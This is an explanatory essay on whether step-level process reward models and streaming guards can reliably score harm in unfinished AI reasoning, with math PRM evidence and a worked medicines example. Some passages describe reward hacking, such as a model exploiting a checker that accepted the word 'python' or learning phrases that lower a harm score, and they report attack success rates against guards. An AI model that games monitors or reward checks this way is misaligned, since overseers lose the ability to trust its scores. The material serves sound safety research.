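# Can step-level reward models reliably judge whether unfinished reasoning is harmful?

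## Step-level reward models and how they are used

A step-level reward model, or process reward model (PRM), scores each step of a language model's response, given the request and the steps before it. Researchers developed the method for mathematics, where a reader can check whether one line of working follows from the last. More recently they have applied it to safety, where the score is supposed to show how harmful the reasoning is before it is finished. Safety has no equivalent check, because an alarming line can be part of a warning and a bland line can be part of a plan to hurt someone.

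### How a model writes a trace and an answer

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It computes a probability for every possible next token, given the request and the text so far. A sampling procedure picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Because the pick is partly random, the same unfinished text, called a prefix, can continue in many different ways.

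Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. How a trace is divided into steps is a matter of convention. *Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Barth and colleagues, 2025) allows a step to be as short as a token or as long as a structured segment. A trace may contain harmful material that the answer leaves out, and a harmless-looking trace may precede an unsafe answer, so *Chain of Risk* (2026) scores the trace and the answer separately, each against 20 safety principles on a scale from 1 to 5.

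Take a user who asks which common medicines should not be taken together, and suppose that the model's trace runs like this:

1. The user wants to know which common medicines are dangerous in combination.
2. Some combinations cause mild discomfort and others cause serious harm, so the serious ones should come first.
3. The worst cases are those in which nobody notices the early signs.
4. For each serious combination, the answer should describe the early signs and say how easily people miss them.

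Without any change in wording, these four steps could lead to a safety leaflet that tells readers what to watch for and when to call a pharmacist, or to help for someone who wants to harm another person and escape notice. Step 3 would give the leaflet's readers a reason to be vigilant, but it would help the other person choose a method.

### Scoring a response and scoring a step

A reward model takes text and outputs a number that stands in for a quality nobody can write down as a rule. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the most common kind learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which people preferred. An outcome reward model gives one score to a finished response; in mathematics this is usually the probability that the final answer is right. The term also covers some models that output a number at every token. But Lambert notes that every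 token gets the final answer's label during training, so the labels don't record a reasoning error in a response that ends with a correct answer.

A PRM takes the request x and steps 1 to t, and returns a score for step t. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, write the standard form as

rₜ = σ(f(x, s₁, …, sₜ)),

where f is the raw output of a neural network and σ is a function that squeezes it into the range between 0 and 1. For the medicines trace this gives four scores: one for the request with step 1, one for the request with steps 1 and 2, and so on. The score for step 3 can't depend on step 4, or on the answer.

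The usual training loss is binary cross-entropy. Each labelled step has a label yₜ of 0 or 1, and the loss for that step is

−[yₜ log rₜ + (1 − yₜ) log(1 − rₜ)],

which the trainer averages over all labelled steps. If the label is 1 and the model's score is 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. If the score is 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. Training adjusts the network to bring the average down, so confident mistakes cost the most. In mathematics a label of 1 normally means a correct step. For a harm score it means a harmful one.

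The loss formula is the same whatever the label refers to. Lambert points out that a step label in mathematics records whether the step is correct, not whether the solution is on the right path. Similarly, a harm label might refer to what the prefix already contains or to what the finished response will probably contain.

Step labels also take more work to collect. Solutions in two mathematical benchmarks that Zheng and colleagues cite average 7.1 and 13.4 steps, so labelling every step takes several times the work of judging only the answer. In return, step labels show where the harm occurs. *Beyond Safe Answers* (2026) suggests that a single safety score for a whole trace may miss an unsafe idea that appears in only one place in a long text. In *HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark of harmful behaviour in reasoning traces, two models' answers received different safety labels for seven requests.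 In two of the seven, the model with the safer label had the larger share of harmful steps. Seven requests is a tiny sample, but it shows that a reward computed from answers alone can favour the model whose reasoning has the larger share of harmful steps.

### Measuring a score's errors

A developer turns a score into a verdict by setting a threshold and flagging everything above it. Several standard measures describe the resulting errors. The figures below come from HaloGuard 2.0, a guard model (a classifier that labels requests or responses as safe or unsafe). Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026, *HaloGuard 2.0*) tested it on data that included 1,689 responses from the WildGuardTest benchmark, about 282 of which were harmful.

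- Precision is the share of flagged items that really are harmful: here 197 of 266, or 74%.
- Recall is the share of harmful items that the detector flags: 197 of 282, or 70%. The remaining 30% are misses.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either is low: here 72%.
- The false positive rate is the share of safe items that the detector flags: 69 of about 1,407, or 4.9%.
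- Calibration is the match between scores and frequencies: of all the steps with a score of 0.8, about 80% should turn out to be harmful.

Precision depends heavily on how common harm is. One in six responses in this test set was harmful. If only one in a thousand were, which may be closer to ordinary traffic, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of about 1.4%, and nearly every alarm would be false. Benchmark F1 scores are therefore a poor guide to performance when harm is that rare.

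### Stopping a response

A streaming guard judges a response while the model is still writing it, so the application can stop the response partway through. The guard in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) labels each token as safe, unsafe or potentially controversial. ResponseGuard, the system in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), rechecks the answer so far after each sentence. Such guards have the same kind of input and output as a PRM with short steps, but most of them read the answer rather than the reasoning trace.

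HaloGuard 2.0 flags a response when the harm probability of a single token reaches 0.975, or when two tokens in a row reach 0.70. Later text cannot reverse the flag. Lenin and colleagues identify two errors that exist only in streaming: flagging a prefix of a response that would have stayed safe, and flagging a response after the user has already seen the harmful part. Stopping the medicines response at step 3 might prevent a useful leaflet, but waiting until the harm was certain might mean stopping halfway through the dangerous answer. Changing the threshold reduces one error but increases the other, and only a better score reduces both. Late flags matter less in a trace that the user never sees, provided the guard still stops the response before the answer.

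### Choosing among continuations

A developer can also let the model write several continuations and use the scores to choose among them. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) describes the two basic procedures. In best-of-N, the model writes N complete responses and the system keeps the one with the highest score. In beam search, the system extends several partial responses by one step, scores them, keeps the best few and repeats. *STAIR* (2025) trained a PRM on pairs of partial solutions and used it for both best-of-N and beam search to make responses safer.

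Frequent scoring requires more computation. *Saffron-1* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a small guard model as the PRM for Llama 3 8B, a chat model, under attacks meant to draw out harmful answers. Increasing beam search from two candidates per step to four cut the attacks' success rate from 78% to 56% but raised the computation from 122 to 320 trillion operations. At around 90 trillion operations, attacks succeeded about 50% of the time against plain best-of-N and about 70% against beam search. The test used a tenth of one benchmark and very short responses, so the exact numbers may not carry over, but the result is evidence against assuming that finer scoring is always worth the extra computation.

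Best-of-N and beam search only compare scores, so it does no damage if a PRM's scores are all too high by the same amount. The damage comes when the PRM ranks a harmful candidate above a safe one. Calibration matters when a procedure uses the value of a score. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) gives the example of methods that use the score to decide how many attempts to make at a mathematics problem. An overconfident PRM makes these methods stop too early on hard problems.

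The number also matters where it acts as a filter. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, estimate for every candidate token the probability V that the finished response will be safe, and forbid tokens for which V falls below a threshold c. Unlike a plain stop, this leaves the model something to write instead. The error that concerns them is interference with a response that would have ended safely anyway, and they prove a limit on how often it happens. If every prompt has the same probability p of a safe response, the share of safe responses that the filter disturbs is at most

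c/(1 − c) × (1 − p)/p.

With p = 0.9, the limit is 1.2% when c = 0.1 and 11% when c = 0.5. The proof assumes the true value of V is known, but a real system has only a learned estimate, and the guarantee can fail when the estimate is used. Einbinder and colleagues therefore tune the threshold on a separate set of responses known to be safe.

When a system resamples until a response passes a detector, extra attempts don't correct for the detector's misses. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reviews earlier work reporting that such errors limit what resampling can achieve in programming tasks, whatever the computing budget. The same limit applies to harm. Suppose 20% of a model's responses are harmful, and the detector misses 30% of those and wrongly rejects 5% of the safe ones. Then 6% of all samples are harmful and pass, and 76% are safe and pass, so about 7% of what users receive is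 harmful, however many times the system resamples.

### Rewarding a model in training

In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses, a reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. A single score for a whole response doesn't show which part raised or lowered it. For this reason, *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) gives different segments of a trace different rewards.

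Other recent methods reward the safety of the trace as a whole rather than of single steps. *One Model, Two Modes* (2026) penalises harmful content in the trace even when the final answer is safe. In *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a guard model scores the trace and answer separately, and gives the trace a higher score if it recognises a harmful request early. Rewarding early recognition seems sensible for plainly harmful requests, but the medicines question isn't one, and a model that learned to announce danger at step 1 would answer it badly.

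Training changes which errors matter, because the model's outputs shift towards whatever the score favours. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty reward checks and concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. In one study, flipping the reward on 40% of mathematics questions left a model at 72% accuracy, compared with 76% with clean rewards. In another, a checker wrongly accepted answers that contained the word "python", and accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. The random errors in the first study mostly cancelled out, whereas the model in the second could trigger the checker's error at will by including that word. In this literature, a wrongly accepted answer is called a "false positive", but for a harm detector the same event is a miss. Nearly all of these studies trained models from a single family, Qwen, and most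 used mathematical tasks. Applying their findings to harm scores is therefore an inference, though a natural one, since a model trained to lower its harm score could benefit from learning a phrase that reliably does so, whether or not the phrase makes the response safer.

### Four tests of reliability

Whether anyone can rely on a harm score for unfinished text comes down to four tests.

1. An agreed target. Two careful people who read steps 1 to 3 of the medicines trace should be able to say what the score is a score of, and should mostly give the same label. Without that, accuracy has no fixed meaning.
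2. Accuracy on prefixes. The score should separate harmful from harmless cases using only the text available at that moment. Good results on finished responses don't establish this, since the decisive evidence may come last.
3. Correct timing. The score should rise when harm begins, neither several steps early nor after the damage. F1 over whole responses is blind to this: a guard that fires on the last word of a harmful answer gets the same credit as one that fires on the first harmful word.
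4. Stability under optimisation. The score should keep its meaning when a model in training, a search procedure or an attacker pushes against it.

Which of these tests matter most depends on the use. A streaming guard is only useful if its timing is good. Best-of-N scores complete responses, so timing hardly matters, but every extra candidate adds another chance of picking one that the score wrongly favours. A training reward applies the same selection pressure over thousands of updates, so a PRM that works well as a monitor may still be a bad reward.

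## What "harmful so far" can mean

Suppose a PRM reads the first three steps of the medicines trace and returns a harm score of 0.75. This could mean that the text already contains something fairly dangerous, that three out of four responses that begin this way end up harmful, or that step 3 made the response much more harmful than it was after step 2. The score could be right under one of these interpretations and badly wrong under another, so we can't judge its accuracy without specifying which quantity it should match.

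### Four targets

As before, x is the request, and y≤t is the response through step t. A judge is any procedure, human or automatic, that takes a text and returns a harm value between 0 and 1.

The content score is a judgement of the harm already present in the prefix, ignoring what may follow:

C(x, y≤t) = judge(x, y≤t).

The judge has to treat the prefix as if it were the whole text. This is somewhat difficult because people who read an ominous sentence tend to guess the rest. For the guard in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the Qwen team told a judge model to assess only the tokens it was given, without predicting what comes next. None of the four steps in the medicines example names a medicine, a quantity or a symptom, so each has a content score of 0.

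The forecast score is the expected harmfulness of the finished response, given the prefix and a stated source of continuations q:

V(x, y≤t) = E[judge(x, finished response)],

where the expectation runs over the continuations that q might write after y≤t. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, train a streaming guard called StreamGuard on this target. If the judge only ever returns 0 or 1, V is the probability of a harmful ending. (Einbinder and colleagues use V for the probability of a safe ending, so theirs runs the other way.) To separate a forecast from a judgement of the present text, Kavumba and colleagues use an opening clause that announces instructions for a bomb but breaks off before giving any. Its content score is low. Its forecast is high if the likely continuations supply what the clause announces.

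For a reasoning trace, the developer also has to decide whether the judge reads both the trace and the answer or only the answer. The two choices give different forecasts for the same prefix. In the worked example below, the judge reads only the answer.

The step contribution is the change in the forecast caused by adding one step:

Δₜ = V(x, y≤t) − V(x, y≤t−1).

*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) argues for the equivalent quantity in mathematics, the change in the probability of reaching a correct answer. In its example, a beam search compares steps from two partial solutions. The next step from the more promising solution lowers the chance of success by 0.05, while the next step from the less promising one raises it by 0.20. A search that ranks by the forecast keeps the damaging step and discards the helpful one, because the forecast mixes the quality of the step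 with the quality of everything before it. A harm forecast has the same problem, since a careful step after a dangerous request can score worse than a reckless step after an innocent one.

The step role is what a step does in the whole trace, such as warning, justifying or carrying out. It is a category rather than a number, and it needs the whole trace as input:

role(t) = g(x, y≤T, t),

where T is the last step and g is whoever or whatever assigns the roles. Step 3 of the medicines trace has a different role in each of its two endings, and a PRM, which sees only the prefix, can at best give each role a probability. Some of the labels in *HarmThoughts* depend on later text in this way.

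Work on mathematical reasoning makes a similar distinction. Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, call a score of the steps already written a reward and a score of the eventual answer a value. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, reserve the name PRM for a model that judges the current step. They point out that developers who label steps by sampling continuations are training a value model, even if they call it a PRM. The same confusion can arise in safety, where users can't tell from the name "PRM" whether a system's scores are content scores or forecasts.

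### Estimating a forecast by sampling

Nobody can calculate V exactly, because the number of possible continuations grows exponentially with their length. The Monte Carlo estimate replaces the expectation with an average over M sampled continuations:

V̂(x, y≤t) = (1/M) × Σₘ judge(x, y≤t followed by continuation m).

For StreamGuard, Kavumba and colleagues sampled four continuations from each of four models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen2.5, and had an existing guard model judge all sixteen. Suppose someone does the same after each of the four steps in the medicines trace, using a judge that returns 0 or 1, and the number of unsafe continuations is 1 after the first step, then 2, 12 and 3.

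| After step | Unsafe endings out of 16 | Forecast score | Step contribution | Content score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.06 | – | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.13 | +0.06 | 0 |
| 3 | 12 | 0.75 | +0.63 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.19 | −0.56 | 0 |

The table gives no contribution for step 1 because calculating it would require sampling another sixteen continuations from the request alone. The forecast after step 4 is still higher than after step 2, yet step 4 did more than any other step to make the response safe. A reward based on the forecast would therefore rate step 4 slightly below step 2, whereas a reward based on contributions would strongly favour step 4. The content score gives no reason to prefer one step over another.

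These estimates come from small samples. If the continuations are independent, the standard error of V̂ is

√(V(1 − V)/M),

which is 0.125 when V is 0.5 and M is 16. An estimate for a prefix with a true value of 0.5 will therefore often come out as low as 0.38 or as high as 0.62. Halving the error takes four times as many continuations, and getting it down to 0.05 takes 100 for every step. Contributions are noisier still, since each is the difference between two uncertain numbers. Step 2's contribution of +0.06 has a standard error of about 0.10, so it could easily be zero or negative. Step 3's +0.63 has a standard error of about 0.14 and is clearly real. Sixteen continuations are enough to find a sudden turn in a trace, but a slow drift towards harm, a few hundredths per step, would be invisible from one step to the next.

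None of this accounts for mistakes by the judge. If the judge labels every frank discussion of overdose symptoms as harmful, sampling a thousand continuations will make the estimate more precise but won't correct that error.

An alternative that takes less compute is to ask a model for one prediction. *FreoStream* (2026) prompts a model to summarize the content most likely to follow the prefix and to focus on high-probability outcomes rather than rare ones. The result is closer to the most common ending than to an average over endings. After step 4 of the medicines trace, 13 of the 16 endings are safe, so the summary would probably describe a safety leaflet and leave out the other three. Whether that omission matters depends on how bad those three are.

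### Learning a forecast from final labels

Often a developer has only finished responses with one label each, and no sampled continuations. The simplest option is to copy that label to every prefix, as trainers of token-level outcome reward models do. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats the copied label as a Monte Carlo estimate with a single sample, because it records how one continuation of that prefix turned out. Under this interpretation, a "harmful" label on step 1 need not mean that step 1 was itself harmful.

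Cross-entropy training turns these single samples into a forecast. Let p be the fraction of training examples with a given prefix that ended harmfully. If the model outputs r for that prefix, its average loss there is the usual cross-entropy formula with p in place of the label. The derivative with respect to r is −p/r + (1 − p)/(1 − r), which is zero only at r = p, so the loss is lowest when the model outputs the fraction that ended harmfully. This output is a forecast in which q is the mixture of people and models that wrote the training responses. For example, if 3 of the 16 training responses with the four medicines steps ended unsafely, the best output is about 0.19, even though every label was 0 or 1. Yu and colleagues proved the corresponding result for squared error.

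In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) had already used this kind of training to steer a language model. They trained a classifier on every prefix of a text, each labelled with the finished text's label, then multiplied the probability of each candidate next token by the classifier's forecast. One task was to complete a couplet with a ten-syllable line that rhymed with "fear". After seven syllables, the system chose "pretty" because it left room for "clear" as the tenth. A classifier that only checked the present text would have had no basis for favouring "pretty". Similarly, a harm forecast can respond to a step that contains no harm but leads towards it.

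A real dataset rarely contains the same long prefix twice, so the network has to generalise from prefixes that it treats as similar, and it may learn the wrong similarities. Lenin and colleagues observe that in typical collections of responses, nearly every harmful response is harmful from its first token. A guard trained on such data might forecast harm fairly well there by judging only the request, but it would give all four steps in the medicines example much the same score and miss the change at step 3.

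The equivalence also depends on the plain loss and unfiltered data, and developers often change both. Suppose one in six responses is harmful, and a developer rebalances the training set until half are. This multiplies every prefix's predicted odds of harm by five, so a prefix with a true forecast of 0.19 now gets 0.54. Its rank may not change, but anyone who reads the score as a probability will be misled. Gao and colleagues add a margin to the loss that pushes the scores of successful and unsuccessful prefixes apart, and they say the result is no longer a strictly calibrated probability. Their step signal is the difference between two unbounded scores, so it isn't a change in probability either.

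*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem in a safeguard for Anthropic's Claude models. The training labels cover whole exchanges between a user and the model, but the safeguard needs a verdict at every token. One component is a linear probe, a very small classifier that reads the language model's internal activations. The simplest approach would train the probe to predict the exchange's label at every token, which is final-label training again. The paper instead changes the loss to concentrate on the tokens that matter most for the verdict, so the probe can confidently call a prefix harmless even if the exchange turns harmful later. That is sensible for a safeguard that shouldn't react to innocent openings, but it makes the score less of a forecast and more of a content score.

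Kavumba and colleagues object to copied labels because they mark openings such as "I" or "The" as unsafe whenever the response that follows is unsafe. Given enough data, this adds noise rather than bias, because safe responses that start with "The" bring the score back down, but the noise is large. When the true value is 0.5, an estimate from one continuation has a standard error of 0.5, compared with 0.125 for an estimate from sixteen. Sampling sixteen continuations requires sixteen extra generations and sixteen extra judgements for every labelled prefix. Sampling also lets the developer choose q, whereas copied labels fix q as the source of the old responses. Lambert makes a similar distinction between outcome reward models, which learn offline from fixed labels, and the value functions of reinforcement learning, which learn from the current model's own outputs.

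### Marking the onset of harm

A developer can also look for the harm onset, the first point where the text itself is harmful, and label everything before it safe and everything from there on unsafe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a way to find that point automatically in a response already labelled unsafe or controversial. For each token, several models continue the prefix up to that token, and the token becomes a candidate if a guard model judges at least 85% of the completed responses unsafe or controversial. A second model then judges the prefix alone. The first token flagged by both checks is the onset, and that token and all later ones receive the response's label.

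The procedure combines a forecast with a content score. The Qwen team didn't rely on the forecast alone because some models write harmful continuations whatever the last token was, so sampling can make a harmless token look dangerous. In the medicines trace, step 3 would fail both checks because 75% is below the threshold and a judge restricted to the text so far should find nothing unsafe in it. Even if 15 of 16 endings were unsafe, the second check would delay the unsafe label until the text itself showed signs of harm.

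An onset label can't be taken back, and this sets it apart from a forecast. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, build a mathematical PRM on an irreversible event of this kind. They define a wrong state as one from which the reasoning can no longer reach the correct answer, and let h(t) be the probability that step t enters it, given that no earlier step did. The probability of still being on a correct path after step t is then

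S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)).

With h = 0.1 at each of two steps, S falls to 0.9 and then to 0.81, and it can never rise. The reward for a step is log(1 − h(t)), so the rewards add up to the logarithm of the probability that the final answer is correct. If the same model were applied to safety, 1 − S(t) would be the probability that harm has already begun, and it could never fall. A forecast can fall, as it does from 0.75 to 0.19 at step 4. An onset model couldn't represent that drop, but it wouldn't need to for the medicines trace, because its score should have stayed at zero.

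Onset labels therefore suit a developer who wants to know when a guard should have stopped a response that did become harmful. They don't measure how risky the prefix was before that point. A guard trained on them that flags the response two sentences early is counted as wrong, even if every likely continuation was dangerous. StreamGuard's forecasts and the onset labels of Qwen3Guard's streaming version will differ most in those two sentences.

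### The argument from incompleteness

Someone could object that scoring unfinished reasoning for harm means trying to measure something that doesn't exist yet. The objection has two premises. The first is that only a finished text can be harmful, because the harm comes from its content as a whole. The second is that the same prefix can lead to a harmful or a harmless ending, as in the medicines trace. If both are true, nothing in the prefix settles whether the response is harmful, so a harm score for the prefix can't be right or wrong.

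The premise about finished acts holds for some harms, but not for dangerous information. A slur or a false medical claim may turn out to be a quotation that the next sentence condemns, in which case the text as a whole doesn't assert it. But if an answer sets out a complete method for hurting people and then ends with a refusal, the reader still has the method. Kavumba and colleagues call the time between displaying text and judging it an exposure window, and a user can read a great deal in that time.

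Telling someone a dangerous fact is better treated as an act of its own, which can be complete before the response is. A defender of the premise might reply that the harm happens only when the reader uses the method. But that would be equally true of a finished response, so no text would have a harm score at any stage, and the objection would no longer be about incompleteness.

Yang and Klein call a property prefix-checkable if a writer can guarantee it by never choosing a word that immediately breaks the rule. Poetic metre is often prefix-checkable, but topic and formality are not. "The response contains no working method for poisoning someone" is roughly prefix-checkable, because no later sentence can remove the method once it's there. "The response doesn't promote poisoning" isn't, because the next paragraph can reverse the meaning of the one before it.

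For prefix-checkable harms, a content score of C = 1 implies a forecast of V = 1, whichever model writes the continuation, as long as the judge counts dangerous information wherever it appears. The information is already in the prefix, so every possible finished response is harmful. The converse is false, because a prefix with no harm in it can still lead to a harmful ending every time. If the judge scores a response mainly by its ending, C = 1 no longer implies V = 1. A closing refusal would then lower the forecast even though the prefix already contained the dangerous information, and a PRM trained on those forecasts would learn to reward the refusal.

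Reasoning traces are a harder case because the user may never see them. Dangerous information in a hidden trace hasn't reached anyone, and the model may still leave it out of the answer. The trace has a high content score, but whether anyone is harmed depends on what happens next. This makes the premise about finished acts somewhat more plausible for hidden traces, unless they are stored, published or shown on request.

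Many prefixes, including the first three medicines steps, can lead to either a harmful or a harmless ending. This doesn't count against a forecast, which by definition assumes that the ending is open. One response that turns out to be a leaflet doesn't refute a forecast of 0.75, but poor calibration over many such prefixes would. Testing calibration requires letting the continuations run somewhere safe, because a guard that stops every response above its threshold prevents anyone from seeing how those responses would have ended.

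Open endings limit how accurately a guard can decide when to stop a response. Suppose 1,000 responses reach a point where the true forecast is 0.75, and nothing in the prefixes tells them apart. Stopping them all cuts off 250 that would have ended safely, while stopping none lets 750 harmful ones through. No rule that reads only the prefix can make fewer than 250 errors, not even a PRM that predicts V perfectly. At a forecast of 0.5, such a rule does no better than a coin toss. Some of the false stops that Lenin and colleagues describe are therefore unavoidable at that point in the text, and only waiting for more of the response can reduce them.

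The argument from incompleteness works against the step role when that role depends on text that doesn't exist yet. It doesn't work against the content score for information that nobody can withdraw, or against the forecast. It does limit what people may conclude from the forecast. A forecast of 0.75 may be a good reason to pause a response, but it doesn't mean that the text so far is harmful or that the user has done anything wrong.

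### Whose continuations?

The definition of V names a source of continuations, and changing the source changes the answer. Suppose a more cautious model continues the medicines trace after step 3, and only 2 of its 16 endings are unsafe. Its forecast is 0.13, compared with 0.75 for the original source, although not a word of the prefix is different. Both numbers can be correct. Kavumba and colleagues allow q to be a mixture,

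q = α₁π₁ + α₂π₂ + … + αⱼπⱼ,

where each π is one model's distribution over continuations and the weights α add up to 1. An equal mixture of the original source and the cautious model gives a forecast of 0.44, which describes neither of them.

The forecast carries no information about the text if the continuation model behaves the same way whatever it is given. A model that always refuses gives V = 0 after every step, and one that turns any opening into something harmful gives V close to 1, so the step contributions are zero or nearly zero in both cases. Setlur and colleagues describe the same effect in mathematics, where a very strong model can reach the right answer from almost any step and a very weak one from almost none, so neither model's success rate separates good steps from bad ones. Kavumba and colleagues accordingly warn against continuation models that give generic openings a high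 risk estimate or lower the estimate by refusing too often.

The choice of model used to generate continuations affects how well a guard performs. StreamGuard caught 93.8% of unsafe responses on time when trained on continuations from Llama 3 8B alone, but 85.9% when trained on those from Qwen2.5 7B alone. The architecture and evaluation were the same, so the gap comes from the training forecasts. Two guards can therefore disagree about a prefix without either being wrong about it, and an accurate forecaster trained on one source of continuations will score lower on a benchmark built with another.

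A forecast thus depends on both the text and the model that continues it. For a streaming guard, the natural q is the deployed model with its actual sampling settings, since it produces the endings that users would otherwise see. In reinforcement learning, q changes during training. Gao and colleagues note that the value of the same prefix can change as a result, so they keep updating their reward model on recent outputs. An old score of 0.75 for step 3 of the medicines trace would overstate the current risk if training had since made the model more cautious, and understate it if training had made the model less cautious. The change would not be visible in the step itself. A published trace has no natural q, because anyone can continue it with any model, and a forecast based on a well-behaved model is little guide to what a malicious reader could do with the same text.

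## Evidence from step scoring in mathematics and code

Mathematics researchers could judge a step by its content or by where it leads, and some early labels mixed the two. *AutoPRM* (2024) took its definition of a significant error from 2022 work by Uesato and colleagues. A step has such an error if its reasoning is incorrect, which is a fault in the step itself, or if nobody can reach the correct solution without revising it, which depends on everything that could follow. The two conditions usually coincide in simple arithmetic, because a wrong sum leads to a wrong answer, but they often don't on harder problems.

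### Human labels for each step

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) built the first large set of human step labels. A model based on GPT-4 wrote solutions to competition problems, and people marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. The dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Labellers saw the correct final answer but no worked solution. Before joining the main phase, they had to match the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions.

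The paper describes "neutral" in two ways. Its main text uses the label for ambiguity, such as a subtly misleading step or a poor suggestion that is technically valid. Its summary of the labelling instructions uses it for a correct and reasonable step that makes no progress. Whether neutral steps counted as good or bad hardly affected the results. When the PRM was used to pick one of 1,860 solutions per problem, the pick was correct for 78.2% of problems if neutral steps counted as good and 77.4% if they counted as bad. The treatment of ambiguous steps matters more in a harm score, as step 3 of the medicines trace shows.

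In the main phase, labellers stopped at the first step they marked negative. Lightman and colleagues reason that, without an easily checked answer, deciding whether a solution is correct amounts to finding its first mistake, so recording where that mistake is takes little extra work. Most of the solutions they chose to label were ones that the current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, so the PRM must have scored at least one step wrongly in each. In a smaller simulation, each label on solutions selected this way was worth about 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions.

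An outcome reward model did only slightly better than a majority vote among the candidate solutions, while the PRM did much better than both, especially when there were more candidates. Because the two reward models had different training data, Lightman and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison, using the large PRM to label training data for smaller models. Models trained on step labels did better than those trained on outcome labels at every dataset size. On 234 newer exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, the solutions chosen by the PRM were correct 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome model.

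All these results measure final-answer accuracy. They are good evidence that step scores help to choose a solution, but a PRM could help with that and still often misidentify which step in a wrong solution contains the error.

### Labels from sampled continuations

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced human annotators with Monte Carlo estimation. It defined a step's quality as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To estimate this, the researchers had a model continue each prefix eight times and compared its answers with the known one. The soft label is the share of continuations that reach the correct answer, and the hard label is 1 if at least one does and 0 otherwise. This method labeled the steps of about 440,000 solutions.

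When the resulting PRM chose among 256 solutions from DeepSeek 67B, accuracy was 93.3% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and 47.0% on 500 problems from the harder MATH set, compared with 92.6% and 45.3% for an outcome reward model. As a training reward, the PRM raised Mistral 7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 77.9% to 84.1%, while an outcome reward raised it to 81.8%. The PRM also chose correct MATH solutions more often than one trained on PRM800K. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to their larger dataset and partly to a mismatch between PRM800K, which labels solutions by GPT-4, and the test, which used solutions by weaker open models.

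They also checked 160 GSM8K steps by hand. With four continuations from a 70-billion-parameter model, 86% of the hard labels were correct. More continuations made the hard labels worse, which may seem odd for a sampling method. If a model has a probability p of recovering from a wrong step, the chance that the step gets a good label from N continuations is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

With p = 0.1, a wrong step has a 34% chance of passing with four continuations and a 57% chance with eight, because each extra continuation gives it another chance to pass. Soft labels don't have this problem, and they moved closer to the human labels as the number of continuations grew.

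### Finding the first error

A direct test of step scoring must compare the PRM's verdict with a known error location. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions by twelve open models to problems ranging from grade school to olympiad level. The system under test must identify the first wrong step or report that every step is correct. Steps after the first error don't count because it is unclear whether they should be called correct. For example, if a solution gives x = 2 where x should be 3, the algebra that follows may be valid without helping to solve the problem.

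ProcessBench defines its F1 score as the harmonic mean of two accuracies: the share of flawed solutions in which the system locates the error, and the share of correct solutions that it accepts.

The ProcessBench annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics, but they hesitated so much on the hardest problems that Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions. Three people labelled each solution, and the researchers added up to two more if the first three disagreed. They discarded the solution if no three of the five agreed, which happened about 30% of the time. Even among the flawed solutions kept from Omni-MATH, the hardest subset, the first three annotators agreed on only 48%. ProcessBench scores therefore measure performance only on solutions where at least three experts agreed, and a PRM would presumably do worse on the discarded ones.

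A correct final answer can also be a poor guide to whether the steps are sound. Among solutions with a correct answer, 3.5% of those for GSM8K problems were labelled as containing a flawed step, compared with 51.8% of those for Omni-MATH problems.

### Why continuations mislabel steps

In the *Lessons* paper, Zhang and colleagues also tested PRMs trained on labels from different sources. The best-of-8 column below shows the average accuracy, over seven benchmarks, of the final answers each PRM chose, and the last column shows its F1 score on ProcessBench.

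| Source of step labels | Training examples | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Continuations (new data) | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| A language model judging each step | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

Human labels gave by far the best error detection, despite being the smallest dataset. Best-of-8 accuracy differed little among the four datasets and was highest for the new continuation data. A majority vote scored 66.2, higher than all four. A developer who looked only at best-of-8 would have chosen the wrong labels for finding errors.

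Labels based on continuations can be wrong in both directions. A wrong step can get a good label if the model later corrects the mistake or makes a second one that cancels it. A valid step can get a bad label if the problem is hard and the model fails to solve it. Suppose the model succeeds 10% of the time whether it continues from a valid step or a wrong one. All eight continuations fail with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%, so the hard label is incorrect for the valid step 43% of the time and for the wrong step 57% of the time. The labels have the same distribution for both steps, so sampling more continuations would not distinguish them.

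These are errors only if the success rates are meant to measure whether the step is correct. They are accurate as forecasts for that particular model. A harm label based on continuations is likewise a forecast of what the model will write rather than a score of what it has already written.

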